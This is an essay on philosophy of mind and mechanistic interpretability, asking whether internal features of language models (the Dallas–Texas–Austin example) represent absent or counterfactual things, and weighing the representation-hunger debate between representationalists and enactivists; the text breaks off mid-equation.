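# Whether composed features inside neural networks represent absent or counterfactual things

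## The question and the terms it needs

Philosophers of mind who study mental representation have long asked how a physical state, in a brain or a machine, can be about something else, including something far away or made up. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out which internal parts of a neural network produce which behaviour, now report states inside language models that also seem to be about things. Some of these states seem to be about things that the model's input text never mentions.

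In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin". Dallas is in Texas and Austin is the capital of Texas, so a person working out the answer would think of Texas along the way. The word "Texas" does not occur in the prompt. The model may have passed through an inner state about Texas, or its training may have left it disposed to follow strings like this one with "Austin" without any such state. Suppose researchers find a pattern of activity inside the model that turns up whenever Texas is relevant. What more would have to be true for the pattern to be about Texas, and not just to occur at the right times?

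### From text to activations

A language model is an artificial neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. For any stretch of text, it computes a probability for each possible next piece of text. Training adjusts the weights so that the piece that came next in the training text gets a higher probability. Nobody writes the rules the model uses to make these predictions. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the resulting strategies as inscrutable to the model's developers.

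In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) explain the steps of the computation for philosophers. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. At first, the vector for "capital" is the same in every text. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention computes a weighted mix of information from other tokens for every token, with more weight on the relevant ones. A second operation, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), processes each position separately using neurons, simple units that each apply a fixed function to a weighted sum of their inputs. Attention and the MLP both add their results to the vector already at each position, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. At the last layer, the model computes the probabilities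 of the next token from the total at the final "is", which by then can hold information from "capital", "state" and "Dallas".

Activations are the values these parts take on for a particular input. They change from prompt to prompt, while the weights stay fixed. Whatever the model has learned about Texas is always stored in the weights, much as a sleeping person still knows the capital of Texas. A pattern of activations during a single forward pass, or run through the layers, is the candidate for a state about Texas in that run.

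After each forward pass, the model appends a token to the text and runs again on the longer text. If it writes "Dallas is in Texas" before answering, "Texas" is already in its input when it computes the answer. The puzzle is about steps inside a single forward pass, which the model has not written out.

### Features, circuits and interventions

A single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things, so a network rarely has one neuron for a concept such as Texas. The common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network holds more concepts than it has neurons by storing them as overlapping patterns. Researchers therefore look for directions instead of single neurons. If each neuron's activation is one coordinate, the activations of a whole layer are a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model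 Alignment* (2026) defines a feature as a direction in this space that corresponds to a concept people can interpret. The further the point lies along the direction, the more active the feature.

These directions come without labels, and researchers need a tool to find them. The best-known tool is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to reconstruct a model's activations from a large set of candidate features, only a few of which are active at once. Lindsey and colleagues used a related tool, with 30 million features, that replaces the model's MLP neurons. Someone then reads passages on which a feature is active and gives it a name, such as "Texas", based on their interpretation of those passages. Lindsey and colleagues compare features to the cells of an organism, but warn that cells are well defined, while their own notion of a feature "remains fuzzy".

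A circuit is a set of features or components, with the connections between them, that produces a given behaviour. In practice, what counts as a circuit depends on the procedure used to identify it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) defines a circuit as a sparse subset of the model's parts that still recovers much of the full model's performance on one task when the other parts are disabled, given a specified type of intervention and scoring method. A different task or scoring method may pick out a different subset.

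An intervention is a deliberate change to a network's inner state, made to test what that state does. Researchers can set an activation to zero, push it up or down, or replace it with a value from another run. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) describes this replacement, called activation patching, in three forward passes. The first runs on the original input. The second runs on an altered input, and the researchers record one component's activation. The third runs on the original input again, but with the recorded activation in place of that component's own, and the researchers measure how the output changes. In terms of Judea Pearl's theory of causation, they set a variable by hand and cut it off from its usual causes.

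An example adapted from *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) adds three numbers in two steps, first P = X + Y and then O = P + Z. With the inputs 4, 2 and 8, P is 6 and the output is 14. With 3, 8 and 7, P is 11 and the output is 18. If the 11 replaces the 6 in the first calculation, the output should be 11 + 8 = 19, which neither set of inputs gives by itself. If a network that has learned to add produces 19 when researchers swap one of its activations in this way, they have some reason to think that the activation plays the same role as P.

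### Representation, vehicle, content and target

In machine learning, "representation" is a loose word for any internal encoding that a model can use. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, accept this usage in engineering but object when researchers shift, without further argument, to the stronger philosophical sense. In that sense, a representation is an inner state that stands for something, guides what the system does about it, and can be wrong about it, so it must do more than vary along with something in the world.

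The hardest condition for a representation to meet is that it can be wrong. A sunburn indicates exposure to the sun but cannot misrepresent it. Suppose that the state thought to represent Texas became active on a prompt about Tulsa, which is in Oklahoma, and the model answered "Austin". If the state represents Texas, it misrepresented Tulsa as being in Texas. If certain words merely trigger the state, there is no error, and it could just as well be called a Texas-or-Tulsa state. Theories of content try to explain what makes the first description correct.

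Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, borrow a distinction from that literature. The vehicle of a representation is the physical or computational state that carries the content, such as a pattern of activity in a network. The content is what the representation is about, and it determines when the representation is correct. They point out that interpretability researchers use "feature" both for a direction in activation space and for the thing it matches, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. This ambiguity causes confusion here because "the model has a Texas feature" may mean only that a certain direction exists and that a person named it after Texas. It may also mean that something in the model is about Texas, which is the point at issue. Used strictly, "feature" refers to the vehicle, without settling what, if anything, it represents.

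The target is the thing that a piece of thinking or processing is about. The target can differ from the content. Someone who tries to recall the capital of Texas and comes up with Houston is mistaken because the thought's target is the capital of Texas but its content is Houston.

The philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio, in a paper of 1994, called a target absent when it delivers no signal that the thinker can rely on. Facchin, in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, gives as examples an actress he is not looking at, the number 3 and tomorrow morning's coffee. That is a mixed bag, and for language models it helps to sort it by what is missing:

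- Texas is real but absent. It exists, and people have written a great deal about it, but the prompt does not name it.
- Atlantis is non-existent. There is plenty of text about it too, but no island had any part in causing that text.
- A present-day Texas with Houston as its capital is possible but not actual. All the pieces exist, and only the arrangement is missing.
- A perpetual motion machine is impossible, at least under the laws of physics. The phrase is perfectly meaningful all the same, a point that Millière and Buckner report from the researchers Piantadosi and Hill.

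An account of content that works for a real but absent thing may fail for a fictional or impossible one. The view that a state is about whatever reliably causes it might explain how a state can be about Texas, if only through the training text. It is much less clear how that view could explain a state about Atlantis, or one about a machine that cannot exist and so can never cause anything.

### Two senses of "absent"

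For a person, a thing is absent when the senses do not reach it. By that standard, everything is absent for a text-only model. Dallas is as absent as Texas, because the model has no sensory contact with either. Some philosophers conclude that such a model cannot represent things at all. They argue that a learner with only a dictionary would move from symbol to symbol without ever connecting one to a thing. One reply is that a model's words inherit their reference from the people who wrote its training text. But if the sceptics are right, no state of the model is about Texas, whether or not the prompt names it.

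The Dallas prompt depends on a narrower sense of absence, in which a target is absent from the input when the input text does not mention it. Texas is absent in this sense because the prompt mentions only Dallas. Atlantis is present in a prompt about Atlantis, even though Atlantis does not exist. When researchers compare a language model to an animal that deals with something out of view, they treat the input text as the equivalent of the animal's surroundings, and the strength of the comparison depends on how well that equivalence holds.

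A thing can be absent in either sense while information about it is still available. Facchin describes a tourist who lands at Malpensa airport, some 60 kilometres from Milan, and finds her way to the cathedral with signs, metro maps and her phone. The cathedral sends her no signal, but the signs, maps and phone all carry information about it. The token "Dallas" may be like one of those signs. Writers who mention Dallas often mention Texas too, so the prompt carries information about Texas without naming it, at least for a system that has already learned the association. This leaves open whether the system needs an internal stand-in for Texas at all.

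### Two senses of "counterfactual"

In philosophy, a counterfactual is a claim about how things would be if something false were true, such as "If Houston were the capital of Texas, the governor would work in Houston." Counterfactual content is content of this kind. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2022) uses counterfactuals to test whether language models keep a hypothetical scene apart from the real one. A later paper, *Counterfactual reasoning* (2025), studies "what if" questions in a controlled synthetic setting.

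Interpretability researchers mostly use "counterfactual" to describe an intervention on a network. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, sets components to the values they would have taken on a "counterfactual input". *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) applies the word more broadly, to any activation that a component would not naturally take on the given input, including one set to zero. In these uses, the network's state is contrary to fact, but the input need not suppose anything false. For example, in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), one original sentence begins "Paris is the capital of" and its counterfactual partner begins "Rome is the capital of", which is true when completed with "Italy".

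Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, use "counterfactual" more loosely, for tasks that depart from the usual conditions, such as adding in base nine. But 27 + 62 really is 100 in base nine, so following this unusual convention doesn't require supposing anything false. Their logic problems with premises that violate common sense come closer to counterfactual content.

False and counterfactual representations are easiest to confuse when researchers write a false state of affairs into a network. Millière and Buckner use the phrase "counterfactual board state" when describing edits to a network's internal record of a game of Othello, and they also describe a system that might "evaluate counterfactuals" to plan. If the edited state has content, it is that the board *is* arranged that way, which is false. A planner needs to represent how the board *would be* after some move,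 and to keep that separate from its record of how the board is. An experiment can show that an activation controls the output without showing whether the model can do this.

### The argument

With these terms in place, the case for saying that language models represent absent and counterfactual things looks like this:

1. Thought about what is absent needs inner states that stand in for it.
2. Such a stand-in has content if it meets certain conditions.
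3. Combining parts that have content can extend content to things the system has never encountered.
4. Language models contain states combined from parts in this way.
5. The parts that researchers find by analysis are the model's own.

So some states inside language models have content about things that are absent, and perhaps about things that are not actual.

The argument is looser than a proof, so it can survive an objection to one premise. Someone who denies that thinking about absent things requires stand-ins loses a reason to expect them before looking inside the network, but could still accept them on the evidence found there. The Texas example doesn't test the claim about combination, because the training text mentions Texas so often, but an imagined Texas governed from Houston might test it.

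The claim that the parts belong to the model is harder to give up. According to *Position* (2026), one assumption behind sparse autoencoders is that the tool recovers the model's true features rather than an arbitrary rotation of them. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes that a feature can be useful for controlling a model even when the account of its mechanism is wrong. If the parts belong to the tool, then the discovery that they combine is about the tool, and researchers may have introduced the "Texas" they find between Dallas and Austin.

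## Whether thinking about the absent requires an inner stand-in

The claim that thought about absent things needs inner stand-ins comes out of a dispute over robots. Around 1990, Rodney Brooks built mobile robots and Randall Beer analysed simple artificial agents that worked without an inner model of the world, because signals from their surroundings could steer them directly. Some philosophers concluded that cognitive science could do without representations. Clark and Toribio (1994), in *Doing without representing?*, accepted the results but rejected this conclusion because these systems had only dealt with things they could sense, which they thought was the wrong kind of problem to generalise from.

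They called a task representation-hungry if its target is either absent, meaning it sends no usable signal, or abstract. An abstract target, in their sense, sends signals that are too varied and messy to identify it. Facchin's example is the pope's belongings. The pope's ring and robes look nothing alike, and no kind of light reflects only off things that a pope owns.

### The argument of 1994

When macaques fight, support from a high-ranking female often decides the outcome, and these females tend to support the monkeys that groom them. A sensible macaque therefore avoids a fight with a monkey it has seen grooming one of them. Macaques often do avoid such fights, long after the grooming is over. As Facchin reconstructs it, Clark and Toribio's reasoning about cases like this goes roughly as follows:

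1. The macaque adjusts its behaviour to past grooming and to social rank, so it must have information about both.
2. The grooming is over and sends no signal, and rank shows itself in too many ways for any one signal to reveal it.
3. If the information doesn't come from the monkey's surroundings, the monkey must carry it inside.
4. The obvious way to carry it is in inner states that stand in for the grooming and the ranks.
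5. The robots never had to do anything like this, so their success cannot show that cognition in general works without representations.

Clark and Toribio take their definition of representation from the philosopher John Haugeland, who set three conditions. A representational system coordinates its behaviour with something that is not reliably present, it does so by having something else stand in for that thing, and the stand-in belongs to a general representational scheme.

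The macaque clearly coordinates its behaviour with something that is no longer there, but the dispute is over whether anything in its head stands in for the grooming, so the definition can't settle the case. Facchin also objects that the scheme condition is circular, because it uses the idea of representation to define representation. He is right about the wording, but the condition still seems to include a real requirement. A stand-in should be one of a family, so that a monkey able to register that one animal groomed another could also register the reverse. A lone trigger that fires after one kind of event would not qualify. This condition matters most for language models, where researchers report states built from reusable parts.

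Clark and Toribio say that the macaque case calls for representations "prima facie", meaning until someone finds a better explanation. They deny that it is "simply inconceivable" that counterfactual reasoning or object recognition might one day be explained without representations, but they object that the people who wanted to abolish representations had not produced such an explanation. The argument is therefore about the state of the science in 1994, and later science could overturn it. If the argument works, it shows that a general rejection of representations was premature and gives a reason to look for stand-ins, but it can't show that any particular system has them.

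### Whether absence makes any difference

Later writers often put the point more strongly than the original paper, which posed it as a challenge. Schlosser's *Embodied cognition and temporally extended agency* describes it as the standard reply to radical theories of embodied cognition, which explain human thought and action without representational mental states. Twenty years after the original paper, Degenaar and Myin's *Representation-hunger reconsidered* quoted a 2011 encyclopedia article by Wilson and Foglia, which said that a theory of intelligent behaviour without any representations "faces insuperable difficulties".

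Degenaar and Myin ask whether a target's absence is by itself a reason to posit representations. They describe a woman whose kitchen is in a hallway, where she has to walk around a sideboard. One day someone removes the sideboard, but the lights are off or she isn't paying attention, and she walks the same curve as before. The same process runs in her in both situations, so removing the sideboard doesn't change whether her habit involves a representation of it or is only a trained response to the layout of the hall. Absence alone therefore doesn't turn a response to something into a stand-in for it.

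Degenaar and Myin themselves raise the obvious objection that the woman is failing to notice that the sideboard has gone, not dealing with an absent sideboard. Macaques, by contrast, do well *because* their behaviour fits something that is no longer there.

In visual imagery, the target is normally absent. Many researchers hold that imagining a thing uses much the same processes as seeing it. People who picture an object make small eye movements like those they would make when looking at it, and making random eye movements disrupts the image. Imagining and seeing also involve many of the same brain areas. If seeing means building an inner representation, then imagining presumably reactivates one. But some theorists think that seeing is a skilled way of exploring what is in front of the eyes, with no inner picture in between. On their view, imagining could be a partial and mostly hidden run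 through the same exploration. The evidence of overlap fits both accounts, so whether imagery requires an inner representation depends on whether perception does.

This argument works well against the claim that absence *necessitates* representation, which Degenaar and Myin set out to test, but less well against the argument about the macaques. When someone looks at a red patch, the patch guides the process, because each eye movement brings back a change that depends on the patch. When she imagines one, something else must guide it. Saying that the same process is running doesn't answer Clark and Toribio's question, which was where the information comes from once the target has stopped supplying it.

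Degenaar and Myin's reply about abstract targets is more damaging. Clark argued in a later book that a system can reason about something with many different appearances only if it first reduces them all to one common inner state, whose content is the abstract property. Degenaar and Myin point out that different causes often converge on the same effect. A hand, a breath of air or a magnet can each make a small piece of iron move, and nobody thinks the movement represents hands, air and magnets. Convergence supports a claim of representation only if some theory of representation explains why it should. The same caution applies to a state in a language model that becomes active for "Dallas", "Houston" and "the Lone Star State".

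Degenaar and Myin argue that an inner state shouldn't count as a representation merely because it makes thinking about absent things possible, even if such thinking is defined as representing them. If it did, no finding about the brain could count for or against an inner representation. The inner state also couldn't help explain why the thinking is about anything, since it would get its status as a representation from that thinking. Zahnoun similarly thinks that the argument from representation-hunger confuses the thing to be explained with the thing that explains it, and that its appeal rests on an unscientific principle that like causes like. The fact that a person's thought is about Texas doesn't imply that the machinery behind the thought contains a part that is also about Texas. Zahnoun also finds the argument's notion of representation inconsistent.

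Facchin, who himself rejects representations, thinks both replies treat the challenge as a conceptual argument, when Clark and Toribio meant it only as an empirical one. Their text supports his reading. Still, treating a person's thought and an inner part as interchangeable is a mistake in either version, because it makes the stand-in look like the obvious explanation before anyone has compared it with another.

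### Whether the surroundings withhold the information

Clark and Toribio's argument for inner stand-ins depends on the claim that, in general, if a target is absent or abstract and so doesn't supply the information an agent needs, the environment doesn't supply it either. Facchin calls this claim the informational unavailability presupposition and objects that they assume it without arguing for it.

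Facchin's main counterexample is Benedetta, a tourist travelling from Malpensa to Milan cathedral. He stipulates that this is her first visit, so she has no mental map of the city to follow. She takes the airport train to the central station, finds the yellow metro line and counts three stops. The cathedral is absent for most of the journey, and the trains are abstract in Clark and Toribio's sense, since no special signal marks the right one. Her surroundings still supply what she needs at each stage.

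One case can't refute a claim about what is generally true, but Facchin gives many others. Bartenders line up glasses in the order of the drinks they have to make, so they can see the order instead of remembering it. Several species of wasp chemically mark places they have already searched. Robots with no memory store can learn to solve mazes by using their position relative to the walls to keep track of the information they need.

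One objection is that Benedetta must read the signs and know to follow the one for the metro rather than the one for the toilets, which seems to require representations. Facchin answers that the information was there for her to use, which is all he claims. He isn't trying to show that her head contains no representations. He adds that systems can select information without representing it. For example, a female cricket finds a singing male because her body is built to respond to his song and very little else.

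Facchin also returns to the macaques. Comparative psychologists try to explain behaviour by simple association before they posit anything more elaborate. Monkeys that groom each other also tend to sit and sleep near each other, and dominant monkeys often behave in ways that even untrained human observers can recognise. A macaque might therefore avoid certain fights because of what it can see now, combined with associations it has learned. This alternative is plausible, and an experimenter could test it by removing the visible cues and seeing whether the avoidance persists. But even this explanation requires the monkey to have kept something from earlier encounters. Facchin treats association as non-representational, but whether it is depends on what the stored trace does. The same question applies to a network's weights.

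The more serious problem is with the words "in general". Facchin shows convincingly that environments often hold information about absent things. But Clark and Toribio were answering people who held that *no* cognitive process involves representations, and to refute that claim they only need environments to be poor sometimes and the agent to succeed anyway. Facchin grants that dreaming and unprompted recall look like such cases, but sets them aside as too exceptional to rescue the presupposition. They may well be exceptional, but a claim about all cognitive processes has to cover them too.

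### Whether perception is already representation-hungry

In another argument, Facchin grants that environments don't always provide enough information. A ball casts the same image on the retina as a ball twice the size at twice the distance, so the image isn't enough to tell which one is there. Representationalists usually conclude that the brain has to supply the missing information. In Clark and Toribio's terms, that makes ordinary visible objects abstract. Similarly, signals from a moving arm reach the brain too late to correct the movement as it happens. The arm is therefore absent for the purposes of control, and many theorists posit inner models that predict where it is.

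But Clark and Toribio had conceded that some robots perceive and move without representations. Facchin concludes that if perceiving and moving are representation-hungry, representationalists must admit that their opponents have already explained representation-hungry tasks.

Clark and Toribio conceded only that particular robots could do particular tasks without representations, and they chose those examples because they thought the signals involved were simple enough. It doesn't follow that human vision, which has to deal with ambiguous images, works the same way. The argument from their concession does show that the label "representation-hungry" is too broad to identify which tasks really need an inner stand-in. By the official definition, it covers both buying coffee beans for tomorrow's breakfast and solving an equation, and on common assumptions it also covers reaching for a cup.

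Representationalists might reply that Clark and Toribio meant something narrower, such as complex thinking detached from present surroundings. Facchin groups Grayot's 2025 reformulation, whose title includes the phrase "truly complex cognition", with this reply and says that it "completely misses the mark". He notes that Clark and Toribio spent about two pages saying which tasks they meant, and that Clark went on writing about the absent and the abstract for years afterwards. He adds that even on the narrower reading, anti-representationalists have offered accounts of pretence, mathematics and imagination.

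The point about wording is an objection to Grayot only if he was interpreting the 1994 paper. A reformulation can depart from the original, and there is good reason to reformulate if the original category is too broad. The accounts of pretence and mathematics matter more, because how much of the narrower challenge remains depends on how good they are.

### The sonar network

One of Facchin's cases, an artificial neural network, bears more directly on language models than the wasps and the bartenders do. In 1988, Gorman and Sejnowski trained networks to tell mines from rocks by their sonar echoes. No obvious difference in the echo separates the two, so Facchin classes the targets as abstract. Yet a network with no hidden layers, the layers between input and output, could do the sorting. Philosophers who find representations in neural networks usually look for them in patterns of hidden-layer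 activity, and this network has no such activity. It multiplies each part of the signal by a weight, adds up the results and gives its answer. Facchin concludes that the signal must already have contained enough information for the task.

He reports "a high degree of accuracy" without giving a figure, and he doesn't compare this network with one that had hidden units, though Gorman and Sejnowski studied those as well. If hidden units made no difference to accuracy, an inner recoding of the signal would add nothing in this task. If they clearly improved accuracy, some of the difference between mines and rocks would be usable only by a system that first transforms the signal.

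Neither result would save the presupposition that Facchin attacks. In a network like this, a hidden layer computes its activity only from the incoming signal and the trained connections. It can put the information into a more convenient form, but it can't add anything about this particular rock that was missing from the echo. So the echo would hold the information whether or not hidden layers improved the score. The comparison would test whether recoding helps, which is closer to what Clark and Toribio had in mind when they wrote about abstract targets.

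They could also deny that this was one of their cases. If a weighted sum can separate mines from rocks, the echoes differ in a regular way, but the difference is spread across the whole signal, where people don't notice it. The object is also present and reflecting the sound, so whatever the network shows about abstract targets, it isn't evidence about absent ones.

### Dallas, Texas and the weights

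For a language model, the argument depends on what the prompt supplies. If "Dallas" makes information about Texas available, the model is in Benedetta's position and doesn't need a stand-in.

Benedetta didn't know the route and learned it from the metro map, whereas the trained model had already learned which state Dallas is in, from text it no longer has access to. Someone who can read English but has never heard of Dallas will learn from the prompt that it is in some state, but not which one. A copy of the same network with random weights would get even less from the prompt.

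Facchin says that the environment is rich for agents who are suitably attuned to it, and he could reply that a trained model is attuned to "Dallas". But if that kind of attunement is enough, a quiz question makes its answer available to anyone who already knows it. Information would then count as available whenever an agent succeeds, and the presupposition would be false by definition. A more useful standard counts information as available when an agent with general skills, such as reading, could get the particular fact from its surroundings. By that standard the Dallas prompt doesn't supply Texas, but a prompt that included a page from an atlas would, and so would a web search by the model. The case for a stand-in is therefore strongest when the model has only the bare prompt.

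So the information has to come from the model itself, where it is stored in the weights. Facchin argues that the sonar network's weights aren't representations under either of the two main conceptions he recognises, trackers and structural analogues. A tracker is a state that changes with the thing it represents, as a thermometer's reading changes with the temperature. A structural analogue has parts that correspond to parts of the thing it represents, as a map does. Facchin argues that weights aren't trackers because they stay fixed while the network is running. They aren't structural analogues because each weight contributes to information about many things, and information about each thing is spread over many weights, so there isn't even a rough one-to-one correspondence.

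The point about tracking also applies to language models, whose weights stay fixed from prompt to prompt. The point about structure is less secure because it considers connections one at a time. Single neurons would fail the same test, since most of them also respond to several unrelated things, yet Facchin's own case relies on the view that representations in a network are patterns of activity across a whole layer. If a pattern of activity can represent something even though all its neurons have other roles, then a pattern of weights can't be ruled out just because its connections have other roles too. Someone would have to find a set of weights that corresponds to Dallas being in Texas and show that it doesn't correspond equally well to many other facts. The results could differ between models and between facts.

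If Facchin is right that weights meet neither conception of representation, a trained model can carry information about an absent thing without representing it. The information would be in the weights, and it would guide what the model does even though the prompt doesn't supply it. This is a different problem for Clark and Toribio from the one Facchin describes, because carrying information about something would not require an inner stand-in for it. The absence of Texas from a prompt would therefore not be enough to predict that a model has an internal state about Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin".

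None of this rules out such a state either. The sonar network had no hidden layer, and so no room for representations, but a language model has many hidden layers. Researchers might find a pattern of activity there that occurs both when the prompt contains the word "Texas" and when it contains only "Dallas". Degenaar and Myin's point about the sideboard would then apply. If the pattern is only a response to the word "Texas" when it is present, it does not become a stand-in for Texas when the word is missing. If it does represent Texas in the second case, that will be because of how the model produces and uses it, not because of the word's absence.

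## Explaining thought about the absent without representations

Philosophers who reject internal representations must explain how people deal with things that aren't there. Three cases test their explanations. In the first, which comes from Facchin, a person buys coffee beans for tomorrow's breakfast. In the second, someone remembers an event from long ago although nothing around her brings it to mind. In the third, someone who has just missed a train judges that she would have caught it if she had left earlier. In each successive case, the person can rely less on her surroundings. A supermarket is full of things connected with breakfast, the remembered event may have left traces only in the person, and the earlier departure left no traces because it never happened.

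### Coffee for tomorrow

Kiverstein and Rietveld (2018), in *Reconceiving representation-hungry cognition*, take from ecological psychology the idea of affordances, the actions that surroundings make possible for a creature with the right abilities, such as sitting on a chair. They also draw on enactivism, which explains the mind through the activity of living creatures, for the idea that complicated thinking grows gradually out of simple dealings with the environment. They hold that our ancestors never reached a point where they had to start building inner representations. They use "representation" in the strict sense, in which a representation can be wrong, so their disagreement with Clark and Toribio is about more than the word.

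Kiverstein and Rietveld's main example is a man who has to catch the 17.30 train to be home for dinner. The train is absent all afternoon. He looks at his watch, leaves the office at a certain time, locks the door and takes his usual route to the station. At each step he responds to something in front of him, and he adjusts if something unexpected happens. Kiverstein and Rietveld describe him as being in several states of "action-readiness" at once, some lasting seconds and others hours. The longer activity of getting home constrains the shorter ones, such as locking the door. They argue that no step requires reasoning cut off from the surroundings.

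Much the same explanation can be given for the coffee. The shopper knows her way round the supermarket and recognises the packet when she sees it. *General ecological information supports engagement with affordances for 'higher' cognition* (Bruineberg, Chemero and Rietveld, 2018) discusses how present things can guide behaviour towards absent ones. An animal can follow a pheromone to food that it can't yet sense, and a person who wants a beer can go to the refrigerator. People keep beer in refrigerators regularly enough for a refrigerator to be a good guide, even though no law of nature puts it there. The coffee aisle guides the shopper to the coffee in the same way.

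This explains how the shopper finds the coffee once she is looking for it, but not why she is looking for it. She could also buy tea in the same aisle, and most people who walk down it buy neither.

Schlosser argues that this gap is general. People form intentions and carry them out later, often in circumstances they did not foresee. Affordances belong to the present situation, so they can't explain why an earlier decision affects what someone does in it. Habits carry over from the past, but people can also plan things they have never done. If the shopper normally drinks tea and is buying coffee because a guest is staying the night, she has no habit to rely on.

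One reply is that making a decision just is acquiring a disposition. Schlosser accepts that this could be true of simple intentions, such as an intention to invite a friend to dinner the next time you see her at work. It could also be true of the guest's coffee, if the shopper has become disposed to pick up a packet when she passes the shelf. His argument therefore depends on vaguer plans, such as going on holiday sometime in April to a place with beautiful beaches. He thinks no particular type of action corresponds to such a plan, so nobody can have a matching disposition until she has made the plan more specific.

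That seems too strong. Someone with this plan may already be disposed to turn down invitations for April and to read advertisements for cheap flights. But if she learns that her employer has cancelled all leave in April, these dispositions will probably all change at once, and Schlosser could ask why. A single state that represents the goal would explain this, while someone who posits only a bundle of dispositions still has to explain it.

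Kiverstein and Rietveld could answer that the plan is the longer-lasting readiness that constrains all the shorter activities. Schlosser considers a similar proposal, that an intention is a pattern in the whole system of brain, body and environment. He objects that the environment changes too much between forming a plan and carrying it out, so whatever lasts must be in the agent, and must be either a representation or a behavioural disposition. There seems to be a third option, since an inner state might organise many dispositions without having content. Schlosser's argument makes it hard to deny that planning needs something lasting inside the planner, but it doesn't show that what lasts is about the beach. Kiverstein and Rietveld explain how the shopper carries out her plan, but calling the plan a long state of readiness mostly redescribes it.

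### Remembering without a cue

The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro describes deliberately recalling the New Jersey house where he grew up in the 1970s, including where the bathroom was and the Jimi Hendrix poster on his bedroom wall. Bruineberg and colleagues' examples don't help explain his recall, because nothing in front of Shapiro has the role that the refrigerator has in them.

Kiverstein and Rietveld treat seeing the poster as a skilled activity, and remembering it as pretending to perform that activity again without going through the motions. On their account, Shapiro re-enters the states of readiness he was in when the poster was there. They cite the psychologist James Gibson, who suggested that a perceptual system that has become sensitive to certain patterns can also operate without incoming stimulation. Like Degenaar and Myin, they think that if perceiving has no content, re-enacting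 it has none either.

Kiverstein and Rietveld also consider an objection about tasks such as judging whether two objects would match if one were turned by 90 degrees. Someone holding a block of wood can turn it and look, but without the block she seems to need an inner model of it to turn instead. They reply that a model is useful because its states correspond systematically to those of the thing modelled, and that this correspondence already exists between a person's patterns of readiness and the affordances around her. On their view, her skills keep her attuned to the block even when it isn't there.

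This reply concedes a lot. If Shapiro's patterns of readiness correspond systematically to the layout of the house, outlast his contact with it and guide what he writes about it, they have most of the features people expect of a stand-in. But the reply lacks an account of error. Kiverstein and Rietveld's example of misremembering is someone who recalls green walls as blue. Blue walls and green walls afford nearly the same actions, so the difference would have to lie in something like a readiness to say "blue" or to choose blue paint. They say that a re-enactment can fail to resemble the original experience, but a bad photocopy also fails to resemble its original without being mistaken about anything. They would have to explain why the mismatch is an error in the re-enactment but not in the photocopy.

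Facchin notes that some philosophers, including Downey, call the challenge a "scaling-up" problem because explanations that work for perception may not extend to other abilities. One version concerns experiences that aren't perceptions, such as dreams and hallucinations. A sleeper who dreams of a cup is hardly moving, and there is no cup to explore. As with the imagined red patch, calling the dream a re-enactment of seeing doesn't explain what guides it. According to this objection, the best explanation is that something in the sleeper's head stands in for the cup.

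Enactivists reply that there is no correct way to dream. If a dreamed cup passes through a wall, the dreamer hasn't got anything wrong, and a state that can't be wrong isn't a representation. The usual answer is that the dreamer wrongly takes a cup to be present. That answer works for dreams that fool the dreamer, but not for Shapiro's memory, because he never thinks he is back in New Jersey. His memory can still be wrong about the house, however, so memory seems a better case for the objection than dreaming.

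Enactivists can also deny that standing in for something amounts to representing it. A sweetener can stand in for sugar without being about sugar. People who make the objection point to things like bus maps, which stand in for bus routes and can be inaccurate, but maps differ from sweeteners because people use them to find out where the buses go. The absence of the house doesn't show whether Shapiro's brain uses some inner state in a comparable way, which depends on how the state works.

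Another option is to accept that there are inner states but describe only what they do, without treating them as being "about" anything. Facchin counts the philosopher Matej Kohár among those who answer the challenge with non-representational mechanisms. A mechanistic explanation accounts for an ability by listing the parts involved, what each part does and how they are organised. For Shapiro's memory, the explanation might be that living in the house changed the connections between some of his neurons, so his brain can later produce activity similar to its activity when he was there, and this leads him to write about a poster.

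Someone who believes in representations could accept the whole list and say that it describes a representation at work. The disagreement is then about whether adding content explains anything more. Suppose Shapiro remembers the wrong colour, and a decorator restoring the house follows his description. The list explains why Shapiro wrote "blue". To explain why the decorator bought the wrong paint, one has to compare what Shapiro wrote with the wall. A mechanist could reply that the wall is just one more item on the list. This kind of explanation could also be given for the coffee and the missed train, but it is only an outline until someone fills in the parts.

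### If she had left earlier

Kiverstein and Rietveld use the enactivist term "virtual" for things that are real but not yet actual. For example, sugar is food for a bacterium before the bacterium reaches it. To make the idea more precise, they imagine a space in which each point is a possible state of an agent and its surroundings. What actually happens is a path through this space, and the virtual conditions are the nearby points that the agent could still reach by acting. This is the closest they come to explaining a judgement about what would have happened, but they don't work through one.

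At 16.50, catching the 17.30 train is one of these points, but at 17.35 it isn't. The traveller can no longer get onto the train, so catching it is no longer an affordance. Kiverstein and Rietveld can explain how people deal with possibilities that are still open, but regret is about one that has closed.

They could try to extend their account of memory. The traveller has walked to the station many times, so she could re-enact the walk with an earlier start and "arrive" before the train leaves. This would explain the source of the material for her judgement. But she also has to keep the timetable and her walking speed as they were while she changes the time she left, and to treat the result as what *would have* happened rather than as a memory of another evening when she did catch the train. The re-enactment could be the same in both cases, so something else has to distinguish them.

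An experiment in *A non-representational approach to imagined action* (2002) comes closer to judgements of this kind. Van Rooij, Bongers and Haselager handed people a series of rods that got steadily longer or steadily shorter, and asked whether they thought they could reach a distant object with each one. The answers agreed with a dynamical model, which describes how a system's state changes over time. The researchers had extended it from a 1994 model by Tuller, Case, Ding and Kelso.

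The basic idea is to treat the state behind the answer as the position *x* of a ball in a landscape, whose height at each position is

V(x) = kx − x²/2 + x⁴/4

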